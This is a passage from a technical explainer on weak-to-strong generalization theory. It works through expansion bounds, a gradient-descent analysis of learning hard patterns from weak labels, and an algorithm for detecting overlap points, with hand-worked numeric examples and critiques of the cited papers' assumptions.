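The bound depends mainly on the robustness assumption. In the refund example, a robust student still labels the doorstop joke negative after the refund request is removed. A student that relied on the word "refund" would not, so assuming robustness means assuming that the student has already learned to use the hard pattern. The theorem then derives a limit on the student's errors from this assumption.

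A student that perfectly copies the weak model has Δ_hard = 0 and Δ_overlap = 0, and corrects none of the weak model's errors. For the theorem to hold, such a student must fail to be robust on almost all of the overlap points. The theorem excludes copying by assumption and doesn't explain why a real student would avoid it.

In one special case, robustness comes for free. Lang and colleagues show that their framework includes co-training, a method that Blum and Mitchell analysed in 1998, in which two models see different parts of each example. Suppose the weak model sees only x_easy and the student sees only x_hard. If neighbours are examples with the same x_hard, the student has to give them the same label. If the two parts are also independent within each class, then c = 1 and q = 0, and the student's error is at most

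(disagreement with the weak model − α) / (1 − 2α)

where α is the weak model's error rate. This is the earlier formula for random label errors, solved for the true error rate. It confirms that a student restricted to the hard pattern can learn from the weak labels. A student with both patterns doesn't have this guarantee, and for that student robustness remains an assumption.

The simplest model of the data also violates Shin and colleagues' assumption that within every class the weak model's error rate on hard-only points is at most 0.5. When exact zeros replace the easy pattern, the weak model gives every hard-only point the same label, so it is wrong on all of them in one class and on none in the other. The noisy data in the synthetic experiments avoid this problem.

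Both theorems apply to any student that meets their conditions, however it was obtained. They don't show that training on the pseudolabels produces such a student, which would require analyzing the training algorithm. Lang and colleagues suggest choosing the most robust student among those that fit the weak labels well, but they don't propose an algorithm for doing so.

### Expansion measured on real data

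Checking whether a dataset expands is hard because the condition covers many subsets. Lang and colleagues prove that a finite sample is enough in principle, since only sets that correspond to possible students need to expand. Finding the worst such set is still intractable, however. The check also requires true labels to identify the wrong pseudolabels, so it can't be used in the setting weak-to-strong training is meant for.

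The researchers tried an approximation on IMDb film reviews, with the two-word rule as the weak model and linear probes on SentenceBERT as students. Language models wrote paraphrases to serve as neighbours. The researchers trained probes on different samples of the data, measured how far each probe's set of correct answers expanded, and kept the smallest value as c. This value may be too large, because the procedure can miss the worst set, or too small, because it counts only the neighbours it generates.

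In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2025) made a similar estimate for a practical task, outlining cell nuclei in microscope images of rat brains. The weak model was SAM, a general-purpose image segmentation model, with some automatic cleaning of its output. The student was a specialised network that could use six more image channels. To measure errors, they annotated 100 image tiles from the training set by hand and counted each nucleus as correctly or incorrectly outlined.

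| Data | c | Weak model's error | Bound on student's error | Student's observed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative film reviews | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Positive film reviews | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Cell nuclei | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.16 or 0.17 |

The film reviews are the better evidence for the theory. For negative reviews, the bound is below the weak model's error, and the student corrected many of the labels. For positive reviews, the bound is above the weak model's error, and the student did slightly worse than its labels. A high bound is compatible with any outcome, so the second result doesn't test the theory, but it is encouraging that less expansion went with less correction. These are only two classes in one dataset, however. The reported bounds also match the formula with the share of non-robust points set to zero, so they leave out the most important assumption.

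Bai and colleagues included robustness, and estimated that the student wasn't robust at 15% of the points. They compare the bound of 0.32 with an observed error of 0.17 (their table gives 0.16) and conclude that theory and experiment agree well. The comparison shows only that the observed error didn't violate the bound. Since the weak model's error was 0.19, a student considerably less accurate than the weak model could also have satisfied the bound.

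They used the simpler form of the bound by Lang and colleagues:

student's error ≤ 2α/(1 − 2α) × (non-robust share) + (disagreement with the weak model) + α(1 − 1.5c)

With α = 0.19 and a disagreement of 0.17, the three terms are roughly 0.09, 0.17 and 0.07. For the total to fall below 0.19, c would have to be above about 0.92, more than twice the measured value. The tighter form of the same theorem gives about 0.25, which is still above 0.19. The student did improve on the weak model in this sample, but the bound does not guarantee that improvement.

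Shin and colleagues modelled Theorem D.2 on the looser of two results for unlabelled points by Lang and colleagues. In the film review data, expansion from unlabelled reviews to correctly labelled ones was 0.16 for negative reviews and 0.75 for positive ones. Even with perfect robustness, the looser result gives error bounds of about 84% for negative reviews and 58% for positive ones, both worse than guessing. The tighter result, which also uses expansion to the wrongly labelled reviews, gives bounds of 37% and 33%. The students' actual errors were 16% and 29%.

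Both studies measured expansion between correctly and wrongly labelled examples without separating out overlap and hard-only points, so their values of c aren't estimates of the c in Theorem 4.1. The densely overlapping nuclei that Bai and colleagues set out to separate are cells that lie on top of one another and are unrelated to overlap points.

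## How gradient descent learns the hard pattern from weak labels

The expansion bound assumes that the student treats similar examples alike, but doesn't show that training would produce such a student. Oh and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) analyse the training itself. They prove that gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights in small steps to reduce its error on the training labels, can learn the hard pattern from a weak model's labels if there are enough overlap points. The proof covers one artificial kind of data and two specific networks. Its formulas, unlike the expansion bound, include the share of overlap points, the size of the dataset and the length of training.

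### Three patches and two networks

Each example has three patches, each a list of d numbers. Two patches carry information about the label and the third is random noise. If the example were a photo of a dog, the two informative patches would show the face and the tail, and the noise patch would show the grass. The tail might be harder to learn because it is small or often out of frame.

The two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, are equally common. Each has an easy pattern, the vector μ_y, and a hard pattern, the vector ν_y. All four vectors are at right angles to one another, and the noise is at right angles to all of them. The three kinds of example have these patches, in random order and together with the noise patch:

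| Kind of example | Probability | Informative patches |
|---|---|---|
| Easy-only | p_e | μ_y twice |
| Overlap ("both-signal" in the paper) | p_b | μ_y, and either ν_y or −ν_y |
| Hard-only | p_h | two patches, each either ν_y or −ν_y |

The hard pattern is hard because its sign is random. The weak model is a linear convolutional network, which multiplies every patch by the same weights w, adds up the results, and predicts the class from the sign of the total. If it gives ν_1 a score of 2, it must give −ν_1 a score of −2, although both indicate class 1. Body temperature poses a similar problem because very high and very low readings both indicate illness, and no single weight on temperature can capture that.

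Proposition 2.1 states that such a weak model is wrong on exactly half of the hard-only examples, whatever its weights. This is because reversing the sign of all three patches in a hard-only example produces an equally likely example of the same class, but reverses the sign of the model's output. The model is therefore right on one of the two examples and wrong on the other, so ε2 in the earlier notation is 0.5.

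The student is a two-layer network with m filters for each class, where each filter is a list of d weights. The network applies each filter to each patch, replaces negative results with zero (ReLU), and predicts the class whose filters give the larger total. Proposition 2.2 shows that two filters per class, μ_y + ν_y and μ_y − ν_y, are enough for a perfect student. The first gives a positive result for ν_y and the second for −ν_y. Both filters give a positive result for μ_y and zero for the noise and the other class's patterns.

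In Shin and colleagues' synthetic experiments, the student was stronger because the weak model received only half of the input. Here both models receive the same input, and the student is stronger because it can represent a more complicated rule. This is closer to a real pair of language models. The student could also copy the weak model exactly, using w as a filter for one class and −w as a filter for the other. It can therefore represent both a rule that makes all of the weak model's errors and a rule that makes none, and training determines which one it learns.

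### Why the hard-only labels cancel out

The weak model trains on n_wk examples with true labels. It learns little about the hard pattern because examples with ν_y and −ν_y push its weights in opposite directions. Under the paper's conditions, its error on examples with an easy pattern approaches zero, so its total error is close to p_h/2 (Theorem 3.3).

The weak model then labels n_st new examples for the student. The student's filters start with small random weights, so some point slightly towards ν_y and others towards −ν_y. Because ReLU turns negative results into zero, a filter that points towards ν_y receives no update from a −ν_y patch. The two signs therefore no longer cancel out, and some filters can learn ν_y while others learn −ν_y.

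The wrong labels could still interfere with learning the hard pattern. The worked example has 1,000 points, of which 300 are overlap, 400 are easy-only and 300 are hard-only. Suppose the weak model makes no errors on points with an easy pattern. The overlap points then supply 300 hard patches with correct labels. The hard-only points have two hard patches each, so they supply 300 with correct labels and 300 with wrong ones. If every patch counts equally, the effects of the hard-only points cancel out, and the net push towards the hard pattern comes from the 300 overlap points. In the proof for large datasets, the guaranteed growth of the hard pattern at each early step is indeed proportional to p_b‖ν‖², where ‖ν‖, the length of the vector ν, is the strength of the pattern.

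The original mechanism doesn't explain why a student would learn the hard pattern when it could fit the labels on overlap points with the easy pattern alone. Gradient descent partly fills this gap because it strengthens every pattern that correlates with the labels at the same time, even if one would be enough. The student therefore learns the hard pattern from the start, though more slowly than the easy one.

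### What condition C6 requires

In practice the patches don't count equally, because gradient descent gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the student fits that example's label better. In the early phase of training on a large dataset, Oh and colleagues can guarantee only that the weights are between 1/9 and 1. In the worst case, a correct label counts a ninth as much as a wrong one. The 600 correct patches in the example would then count as about 67 against 300 wrong ones, and the student would learn the opposite of the hard pattern.

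Condition C6 rules this out by requiring that

p_b ≥ K × max{p_h, σ_p‖μ‖√(log T*) / ‖ν‖²}

Here K is a large constant, σ_p is the size of the noise, and T* is the maximum number of training steps. The first part requires overlap points to be much more common than hard-only points. The second part ensures that a dataset can contain enough examples to teach the hard pattern and still count as scarce in the sense explained below.

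Oh and colleagues call a large enough share of overlap points "essential to weak-to-strong generalization" and cite Shin and colleagues for the idea. The theorems support it by showing that ordinary training with correct labels on overlap points can make a model accurate on hard-only points. But the theorems assume C6 as one of several conditions that are together sufficient in this model, and the paper doesn't prove that learning fails without it.

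C6 compares overlap points with hard-only points, so it isn't simply a requirement for high overlap density. A dataset with 40% overlap points and 30% hard-only points can fail the first part of C6, while one with 20% overlap points and 0.1% hard-only points passes it. With the worst-case weights above, p_b must be more than 8 times p_h. With the constants given in the proof for large datasets, the ratio must be about 100.

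Such ratios leave the student little to gain. The weak model's error is about p_h/2, so the student can gain at most 5.6 percentage points at a ratio of 8 and half a point at a ratio of 100. The proof is therefore most secure when the weak model has the least error to correct. The simulations described below show large gains when p_b equals p_h, which suggests that C6 is much stricter than necessary.

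### With scarce data, harmless or harmful overfitting

The student can fit a label in two ways. It can learn the patterns, or it can memorise the noise patch of that particular example. Patterns recur across examples and noise doesn't, so the size of the dataset determines which of the two dominates. Data count as scarce when

n_st ≤ σ_p²d / (K(2p_e + p_b)‖μ‖² log T*)

(K stands for constants that can differ between formulas.) Here the student mostly memorises noise and ends up fitting every pseudolabel, including the wrong ones. This need not do much damage, because when the noise patches are very long lists of numbers, those of different examples are almost at right angles, so memorising one barely affects the others or the patterns. Benign overfitting is when a model fits wrong labels perfectly and still predicts new examples well. Meng, Zou and Cao (2023) had proved that it can occur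 in similar ReLU networks when some labels are flipped, and Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, had applied the idea to weak supervision.

Theorem 3.4 compares how strongly the data teach each pattern with how much memorised noise gets in the way:

S_easy = n_st(2p_e + p_b)²‖μ‖⁴ / (σ_p⁴d)

S_hard = n_st p_b²‖ν‖⁴ / (σ_p⁴d)

If S_hard is above a certain constant, the overfitting is benign, and the error of the fully trained student on new examples is at most

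(p_e + p_b) exp(−S_easy/K) + p_h exp(−S_hard/K)

The second term is the error from hard-only examples, and it shrinks quickly as S_hard grows. But if S_hard is below another constant, the overfitting is harmful and the error is at least 0.12p_h. The two thresholds differ only by a constant factor, so the theorem shows fairly precisely where overfitting becomes harmful.

The term "harmful" is slightly misleading here, because the theorem's lower bound on the student's error rules out a nearly perfect student but still allows a large improvement over the weak model. The weak model's error is about 0.5p_h, so a student with an error of 0.12p_h would have corrected about three quarters of the weak model's mistakes.

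S_hard depends on both the number of overlap points and their density, because it contains their product, n_st × p_b². The earlier set of 20,000 points with a density of 3% has more overlap points than the set of 1,000 with a density of 30%, but n_st × p_b² is 18 for the larger set and 90 for the smaller one. If both sets met the paper's conditions, the student would learn the hard pattern better from the smaller one. This is because the student memorises noise from all the examples. What it learns of the hard pattern grows with the number of overlap points, while the interference from memorised noise grows with the square root of the size of the whole dataset.

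This is a stronger argument for density than anything in Shin and colleagues' theory. In this model, doubling the density at a fixed dataset size has the same effect on S_hard as quadrupling the dataset at a fixed density. But the argument depends on noise memorisation, and it is unclear how much noise a large pretrained model memorises when it trains on a task for one or two epochs.

### With abundant data, correction and then forgetting

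Data count as abundant when

n_st ≥ Kσ_p²d log T* / (p_b‖ν‖²)

Multiplying both sides by p_b turns this into a minimum for n_st × p_b, the number of overlap points. With at least that many, the student learns both patterns before it memorises much noise.

Theorem 3.6 states that, under these conditions, at some early point in training the student predicts the true label of every training example, including those with wrong pseudolabels. Its error on new examples has the same form of bound as in the benign case. In the proof, training stops as soon as the student's response to an easy pattern reaches a set level.

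Further training can undo the gain. Once the student predicts most examples correctly, the correct pseudolabels have little weight because the student already fits them, while the wrong ones have almost full weight. If all of the student's outputs have the same size z, a wrong label counts e^z times as much as a correct one. In the 1,000-point example, correct hard patches outnumber wrong ones two to one, so the wrong ones outweigh them once e^z exceeds 2, when the student is about 67% confident in its predictions. If overlap points were 100 times as common as hard-only points, this would happen at about 99% confidence. In this simplified calculation, a higher share of overlap points delays the reversal but doesn't prevent it.

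Oh and colleagues give the same explanation in general terms, writing that the student "may start 'forgetting' learned signals" as it continues to reduce its training loss. They observed this decline in simulations but leave proving it as an open problem. The student's accuracy often levelled off near or below the weak model's. A student that had learned to copy w would also end up at the weak model's accuracy, but the researchers didn't check in their experiments whether the filters came to resemble w.

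Early stopping matters in other theories too. Medvedev et al. (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, find that it enables the student to outperform its supervisor in networks whose first layer stays random. Their student trains on the entire population of pseudolabelled examples, in effect unlimited data, whereas Oh and colleagues' student can outperform its supervisor without early stopping if the dataset is small enough for benign overfitting. Burns and colleagues' language models also often lost accuracy late in training, so the decline isn't limited to toy networks, although it may have a different cause in language models.

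### Simulations and altered digits

The simulation used patches of 2,000 numbers, with ‖μ‖ = 0.4, ‖ν‖ = 0.35 and σ_p = 0.1, and the same mix of points as the 1,000-point example. The weak model trained on 5,000 examples and reached 85.1% accuracy, almost exactly the 85% expected from a model that guesses on hard-only examples. The researchers then trained students with 50 filters per class on datasets of three sizes.

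| Training examples | Expected overlap points | S_hard | Student's accuracy on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 22 or 23 | 0.5 | Stayed close to the weak model's |
| 2,000 | 600 | 13.5 | Rose above the weak model's by the end |
| 20,000 | 6,000 | 135 | Became nearly perfect early, then fell |

With 75 examples, S_easy is about 12 and S_hard is 0.5, which is consistent with a student that has learned only the easy pattern. The student still fitted all 75 pseudolabels. With 20,000 examples, accuracy on new examples rose faster than accuracy on the pseudolabels, as Theorem 3.6 predicts.

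The theorems do not cover this simulation. It violates both C6 and the condition that d must exceed the square of n_wk, which would require patches of at least 25 million numbers. The dataset of 2,000 is also too large to count as scarce under the formal definition, whose upper limit here is below 114. The theory predicted the order of the three outcomes well, but its formal conditions poorly predict where each one begins.

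The other experiment used the handwritten digits in MNIST. Oh and colleagues made the digits 4 to 9 hard patterns by darkening them to 2% of their original brightness, and replaced the border of every image with random noise. They then joined images into pairs that were both even or both odd, and the task was to classify each pair as even or odd. A pair with one bright and one dark digit is an overlap point. If all digits are equally common, about 16% of the pairs are easy-only, 48% are overlap and 36% are hard-only.

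The weak model was a network with one hidden layer, trained on 500 pairs with true labels. The student was a larger convolutional network, trained for 300 epochs on the weak model's labels. The table shows average accuracy over five runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Training pairs | Weak model | Student | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.06% (0.45) | 84.62% (3.95) | −1.4 |
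| 1,000 | 85.93% (0.13) | 88.34% (1.28) | 2.4 |
| 1,500 | 86.42% (1.50) | 88.46% (2.85) | 2.0 |
| 2,000 | 86.69% (0.52) | 87.44% (2.73) | 0.8 |
| 2,500 | 85.86% (1.39) | 86.55% (1.22) | 0.7 |

The gain rises and then falls as the dataset grows, which Oh and colleagues read as the transition from harmful to benign overfitting and then to abundant data. The rise at 1,000 pairs is reasonably clear, but the later fall is less certain because the gains at 2,000 and 2,500 pairs are smaller than the variation between runs. The table gives results only after 300 epochs, so it can't show whether stopping earlier would have restored the gain at 2,500 pairs.

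Both experiments varied the size of the dataset but kept the share of overlap points fixed, so they support the account of overfitting and overtraining more directly than they support overlap density.

### Choosing data and choosing when to stop

Oh and colleagues suggest developing methods to select examples with both kinds of pattern, but they don't test one. Their results imply that the benefit of such selection would depend on how long the student trains. In the simulation, two datasets had the same overlap density of 30%, but the dataset of 20,000 was better for a student that stopped early, and the dataset of 2,000 was better for a student that trained to the end. Comparing data sources after a fixed number of epochs could therefore rank them in the wrong order.

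The effect of selection also depends on which points the overlap points replace. If they replace hard-only points, the student gets more correct labels for the hard pattern and fewer of the wrong labels that later make it forget that pattern. If they replace easy-only points or are added to the dataset without replacing anything, the wrong labels remain. The extra overlap points may then make the data abundant enough that a student that would have done well with full training on the original dataset needs to stop early.

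Theorem 3.6 suggests a rule for when to stop training. At the point it describes, the student's rate of agreement with the pseudolabels equals the share of pseudolabels that are correct, which is about 85% in the simulation. A researcher who knows the weak model's accuracy could stop training when the student's agreement reaches that level, though this doesn't guarantee that the student disagrees with the pseudolabels that are wrong. The rule also requires some true labels to measure the weak model's accuracy.

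## Detecting overlap points without true labels

Selecting overlap points requires recognising them, and neither model's accuracy helps with that. The weak model is usually right about both "I want a refund" and "I want a refund. It makes a great doorstop", because both contain the easy pattern. A good strong model also gets both right. True labels wouldn't separate the two reviews either, since both are negative and they differ only in the joke.

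Hard-only points should be easier to find than overlap points, because they contain nothing the weak model can use and it should therefore be unsure about them. Shin and colleagues' Algorithm 2 uses them to find the overlap points. It treats the examples on which the weak model has low confidence as hard-only, then looks among the other examples for ones that resemble them. It needs true labels to train the weak model, but not for the examples it sorts.

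### Two rankings and two cuts

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Record the weak model's confidence in each example, which is the probability it gives to its top class. With two classes, this lies between 0.5 and 1. (The printed formula has "arg max", which would return the class instead of its probability.)
2. Sort the examples by confidence and find the point where low values give way to high ones. The confidence there is the threshold τ_hard. Examples at or below it count as hard-only.
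3. Give each remaining example x an overlap score, its largest absolute inner product with any hard-only example: s(x) = max |x · x_hard|. To get an inner product, multiply the matching numbers in the two lists and add up the results.
4. Sort these examples by overlap score and cut the list again. Examples at or above the second threshold, τ_overlap, count as overlap points, and the rest as easy-only.

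Both cuts use change point detection, a family of methods for finding where the statistical properties of a sequence shift, such as when a machine starts to run hotter. Shin and colleagues chose binary segmentation, which they credit to a 1975 paper by Sen and Srivastava. In its common least-squares form, the method tries every place to split the list and keeps the split with the smallest total squared distance between the values and the average of their part. It can then split each part again in the same way.

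Every example goes into one of three groups. There is no group for examples with neither pattern, such as "It arrived on Tuesday", so most of these will go into the hard-only group.

### Eight points by hand

Each invented point below has two numbers, x_easy for the easy pattern and x_hard for the hard pattern. If a pattern is present, its number is positive in the positive class and negative in the negative class. If a pattern is missing, its number is a small amount of noise. The weak model uses only x_easy and gives the positive class a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−x_easy)).

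| Point | Kind (unknown to the algorithm) | x_easy | x_hard | Confidence | Overlap score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Overlap | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.88 | 3.20 |
| B | Overlap | −1.8 | −1.6 | 0.86 | 3.38 |
| C | Overlap | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.82 | 4.15 |
| D | Easy-only | 2.2 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| E | Easy-only | −2.0 | 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.20 |
| F | Easy-only | 1.6 | −0.2 | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| G | Hard-only | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.52 | – |
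| H | Hard-only | −0.2 | −1.8 | 0.55 | – |

From lowest to highest, the confidences are 0.52, 0.55, 0.82, 0.83, 0.86, 0.88, 0.88 and 0.90. A cut after 0.55 leaves a total squared distance of about 0.005, compared with about 0.056 for the next best cut, after 0.82. So G and H form the hard-only group.

Point A has an inner product of 2.0 × 0.1 + 1.5 × 2.0 = 3.20 with G and −3.10 with H, so its overlap score is 3.20. D has inner products of 0.42 with G and −0.62 with H, so its score is 0.62. In ascending order, the scores are 0.20, 0.24, 0.62, 3.20, 3.38 and 4.15, and the cut falls after 0.62. The algorithm has classified all eight points correctly.

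The absolute value matters when the hard-only group is short of examples from one class. If H were the only hard-only point, A and C would have inner products of −3.10 and −3.90, lower than those of all the easy-only points, although both contain the hard pattern. Taking the absolute value fixes this if the hard patterns of the two classes are mirror images. These points were designed to have this symmetry, but a language model's activations may not have it.

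### The version used in the experiments

For the language models and the labelling-rule benchmarks, Shin and colleagues replaced the inner product with the absolute value of cosine similarity, which divides the inner product by the lengths of the two lists. One advantage is that an example can't get a high score just by having large numbers. An easy-only point at (20, 0.1) would score 4.18 with inner products, higher than any real overlap point in the table, but only 0.12 with cosine similarity. Points A, B and C still score higher (0.68 to 0.86) than D, E and F (0.05 to 0.16).

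The researchers chose this score after also trying the mean, the median, the 75th percentile and Euclidean distance. They don't report the comparison or how they judged it. If they judged it by the student's test accuracy, they used true labels to choose the score, even though the finished algorithm doesn't need them. Shin's blog post describes the score as a distance, with overlap points lying closer to the hard-only group. On the eight points, distance to the nearest hard-only point also separates the overlap points from the easy-only ones, but by a narrower margin. The distances are 1.4 to 2.0 for the overlap points and 2.4 to 2.8 for the easy-only ones.

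A good argument for using the maximum rather than the mean is that averaging over all the hard-only reviews would dilute the few relevant matches. For example, a review with a refund request and the doorstop joke resembles hard-only reviews with similar jokes, but not the one about the battery and the coffee break.

For neural networks, the lists of numbers were last-layer activations, which gave clearer signals than the raw inputs. When the researchers used raw inputs in a test with the decision-tree method XGBoost, the results were noisier, which they attributed to worse overlap detection. The choice of representation is in effect a third input to the algorithm, although the printed version lists only the dataset and the weak model. The representation also has to come from a model that can represent the hard pattern, or the overlap score can't detect it. In one experiment with labelling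 rules, the researchers used a four-layer network trained on the pseudolabels. Training on wrong labels could distort the activations that the algorithm then uses to look for better examples. A frozen model avoids this problem.

Shin and colleagues ran the change point step with the Python package ruptures. According to *Ruptures*, a software guide to the package, its binary segmentation needs either a fixed number of breaks or a penalty that each extra break must overcome. Shin and colleagues state neither. If they asked for one break, the method finds the best one, since it checks every position. With several breaks, it may not find the best set, because it makes the best split at each stage without looking ahead. Nguyen, Hocking and Truong (2026) explain this greedy approach in the manual for an R package with similar methods. Someone would also have to decide which break is the threshold.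 Shin and colleagues mention K-means clustering as another way to make the cuts. For future work on the score, they suggest influence functions, which estimate how much a training example affects a model's predictions.

### What Theorem 4.2 guarantees

Shin and colleagues support the overlap score with a theorem about their Gaussian model of the data. The theorem concerns three independent points from the same class: an overlap point with mean [μ_easy, μ_hard], an easy-only point with mean [μ_easy, 0] and a hard-only point with mean [0, μ_hard]. Each point has d coordinates, each with normal noise of variance σ².

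The average inner product of the overlap point and the hard-only point is μ_hard · μ_hard = ‖μ_hard‖², because they share the hard pattern. For the easy-only point and the hard-only point, the average is zero. Theorem 4.2 states that the difference between these averages is therefore ‖μ_hard‖², and it limits how often noise reverses the order:

P(x_overlap · x_hard ≤ x_easy · x_hard) ≤ exp(−min{3‖μ_hard‖⁴ / (16dσ⁴ + 18σ²‖μ_hard‖²), ‖μ_hard‖² / (8σ²)})

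Here x_easy is a whole easy-only point, and x_hard is a whole hard-only point. A stronger hard pattern lowers the bound, while more noise or more dimensions raise it.

The synthetic experiments used d = 40 and σ² = 5. If ‖μ_hard‖² = 100, the two expressions inside the minimum are 30,000/25,000 = 1.2 and 100/40 = 2.5, so the bound is e^(−1.2), or about 0.30. ‖μ_hard‖² has to be about 180 to bring the bound down to 0.05.

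The bound is loose, so it's worth calculating the probability itself numerically and comparing the two. The last column of the table shows how accurate an ideal classifier would be if it used only the hard pattern.

| ‖μ_hard‖² | Bound on the probability of the wrong order | Approximate probability | Accuracy from the hard pattern alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.5 | 0.97 | 0.39 | 95% |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.04 | Above 99.99% |
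| 180 | 0.05 | 0.003 | Above 99.99% |

In this model, even when a pattern allows 95% accuracy, ranking an overlap point against an easy-only point by their inner products with a single hard-only point gives the wrong order 39% of the time, which is not much better than chance. A trained classifier can concentrate on the direction that separates the classes, but an inner product with one noisy example picks up noise from all 40 dimensions. Last-layer activations may help because a trained network has already suppressed some of the irrelevant variation, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

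The theorem also doesn't cover the score that Algorithm 2 computes. The theorem compares inner products with one hard-only point of the same class. The algorithm doesn't know the classes, so it takes absolute values and uses the largest one over the whole hard-only group. Using many hard-only points makes a close match more likely for an overlap point, but it also makes an accidental match more likely for an easy-only point. The absolute value of a single draw of normal noise averages about 0.8 standard deviations, while the largest of 2,000 such values averages about 3.6. A guarantee for the algorithm would have to show that a gap remains between the scores of overlap and easy-only points despite this noise, and that the second cut falls within that gap.

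The theorem also assumes that the hard-only point is correctly identified. If the first cut mistakes an easy-only point for a hard-only one, overlap and easy-only points of the same class both have an average inner product of ‖μ_easy‖² with it, so the inner product can't distinguish them. When the easy pattern is stronger than the hard one, the misidentified point can also give the largest inner product for many examples, and the maximum then ignores their comparisons with true hard-only points.

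### Noise in place of zeros

Shin and colleagues claim "perfect accuracy" in detecting hard-only points in their simple model. The weak model is a logistic regression without a constant term, and the easy half of every hard-only point is exactly zero. The weighted sum is therefore zero, the confidence is exactly 0.5, and a threshold of 0.5 catches every hard-only point.

The Gaussian model used for Theorem 4.2 has noise in place of those zeros. The weighted sum is then almost never exactly zero, so a threshold of 0.5 would identify no hard-only points. It would also miss G and H in the hand-worked example, which have confidences of 0.52 and 0.55. Change point detection can tolerate small departures from 0.5 like these, but the departures in the Gaussian model aren't small.

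Suppose the easy pattern allows 95% accuracy, and the weak model is the ideal classifier for points that contain it. On hard-only points, the model's weighted sum is pure noise with a standard deviation of about 3.3. Half of these points have a confidence above 90%, compared with about 85% of the points that contain the easy pattern. Scaling down all the weak model's weights would lower its confidences but keep the points in the same order.

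In the earlier dataset of 300 overlap, 400 easy-only and 300 hard-only points, a cut that puts half of the hard-only points in the low-confidence group also puts about 108 of the other 700 points there. Roughly 42% of the group treated as hard-only therefore has an easy pattern. The other 150 hard-only points score highly in the second ranking because they contain the hard pattern. Even if that ranking separates overlap from easy-only points perfectly, the algorithm returns about 254 overlap points and 150 hard-only ones. The hard-only points, whose labels are no better than chance, make up 37% of what it returns.

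Oh and colleagues analyse artificial data with a similar feature. When the two hard patches in a hard-only example have opposite signs, their contributions to the weak model's output cancel, leaving only its response to the noise patch. The output is therefore not exactly zero there either, but it is close to zero if the weak model has learned to ignore the noise.

### How detection fails

A weak model can be confident and wrong for reasons other than random noise. We can add a ninth point, J, to the hand-worked example at (1.4, −2.0). It belongs to the negative class, but the weak model labels it positive with a confidence of 0.80. J falls in the high-confidence group with an overlap score of 3.86, so the algorithm selects it as an overlap point. Training on it pushes the student's hard-pattern weight in the wrong direction. Algorithm 2 doesn't check whether a pseudolabel is right, so if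 a weak model confidently mislabeled every sentence with a double negative, the algorithm would pass all of those sentences on to the second ranking.

The opposite problem occurs when an example makes the weak model unsure but has no hard pattern. It might be ambiguous ("The laptop is fine, I suppose"), garbled or lacking relevant content. Mistakes in the weak model's training labels can add to this group by making the model unsure about examples it could otherwise have classified. The algorithm puts these examples in the hard-only group and then compares every remaining example with them, so they can also affect how it classifies the rest.

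Suppose the ninth point is instead K, at (0.3, 0.1), with almost nothing in either half. Its confidence is 0.57, so it joins G and H. With inner products, K does no harm, since its numbers are too small to produce a high score. But cosine similarity ignores length, and K points in much the same direction as the easy pattern. D's score therefore rises from 0.16 to 0.96, and all six remaining points score between 0.86 and 0.96. The best cut selects A, which is a real overlap point, and D, which isn't, and it misses the other two real ones, B and C.

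Using only two dimensions exaggerates this effect, because in thousands of dimensions a random direction is nearly at right angles to any other. But the activations of ambiguous texts aren't random. These texts share topics, length and phrasing with other texts, and last-layer activations can reflect all of these. If the weak model is mostly unsure about reviews of printers, a plain "I want a refund for this printer" may score highly because it mentions a printer. A high overlap score is evidence that a text resembles the uncertain examples, but only indirect evidence that it shares a hard pattern with them.

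The cuts can also fail when the confidences have no real break. Because a sorted list always rises, some split always fits better than none. If the confidences are evenly spread from 0.5 to 1, the best split, at 0.75, reduces the total squared distance by 75%. For values that follow a bell curve, which has one peak and no gap, the reduction is still about 64%. A large improvement in fit is therefore not evidence of two groups. If only 10% of the examples in the evenly spread list lack an easy pattern, the algorithm still puts half of the list in the hard-only group.

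The group sizes in the real datasets vary widely. The table gives averages over 20 runs with different random seeds, with standard deviations in brackets. The weak model was Qwen1.5 0.5B for the first four datasets and the Snorkel label model for the last two.

| Dataset | Examples | Hard-only | Easy-only | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Polarity (product reviews) | 5,000 | 407 (29) | 744 (94) | 3,850 (105) |
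| SciQ (science questions) | 4,837 | 1,767 (53) | 831 (49) | 2,240 (44) |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 5,000 | 2,957 (49) | 499 (32) | 1,545 (52) |
| PAWS (whether two similar sentences mean the same) | 5,000 | 2,529 (42) | 1,808 (57) | 663 (43) |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 10,000 | 4,885 (3,004) | 630 (425) | 4,485 (2,621) |
| Tennis | 3,480 | 77 (40) | 680 (706) | 2,723 (693) |

Among the language-model datasets, the estimated overlap density ranges from 13% for PAWS to 77% for Amazon Polarity. A small model plausibly finds clear cues in most product reviews but not in sentence pairs that use nearly the same words. For the language models, the group sizes are also stable across runs, which suggests that the cuts don't depend much on the random seed. But the cuts could be stable without being meaningful, since evenly spread values would also give nearly the same split every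 time.

For IMDb, the size of the hard-only group has a standard deviation of 3,004 out of 10,000 reviews, so an estimate of overlap density from a single run is very unreliable. The variation may be because a label model with a few rules can produce only a limited number of confidence values, so thousands of reviews may share the same one. A slight change in the label model could then move all of them across the threshold at once.

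### Adding detection errors on purpose

To see how much such mistakes matter, Shin and colleagues simulated an imperfect detector on their artificial data. They started with 100 easy-only, 500 hard-only and 10 overlap points, and added overlap points ten at a time. The student always trained on as many points as there were overlap points, but a chosen fraction of its training points, called the detection error rate, were wrongly selected. These were all easy-only, all hard-only or half of each. For example, with 100 overlap points and an error rate of 0.3, the student trained on 70 overlap points and 30 wrongly selected ones.

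Hard-only points, whose labels are close to random, clearly hurt the student, which needed more detected points to reach the same accuracy. The half-and-half mixture also slowed learning. Easy-only points had little effect at low error rates and hurt only at rates of 0.3 and above.

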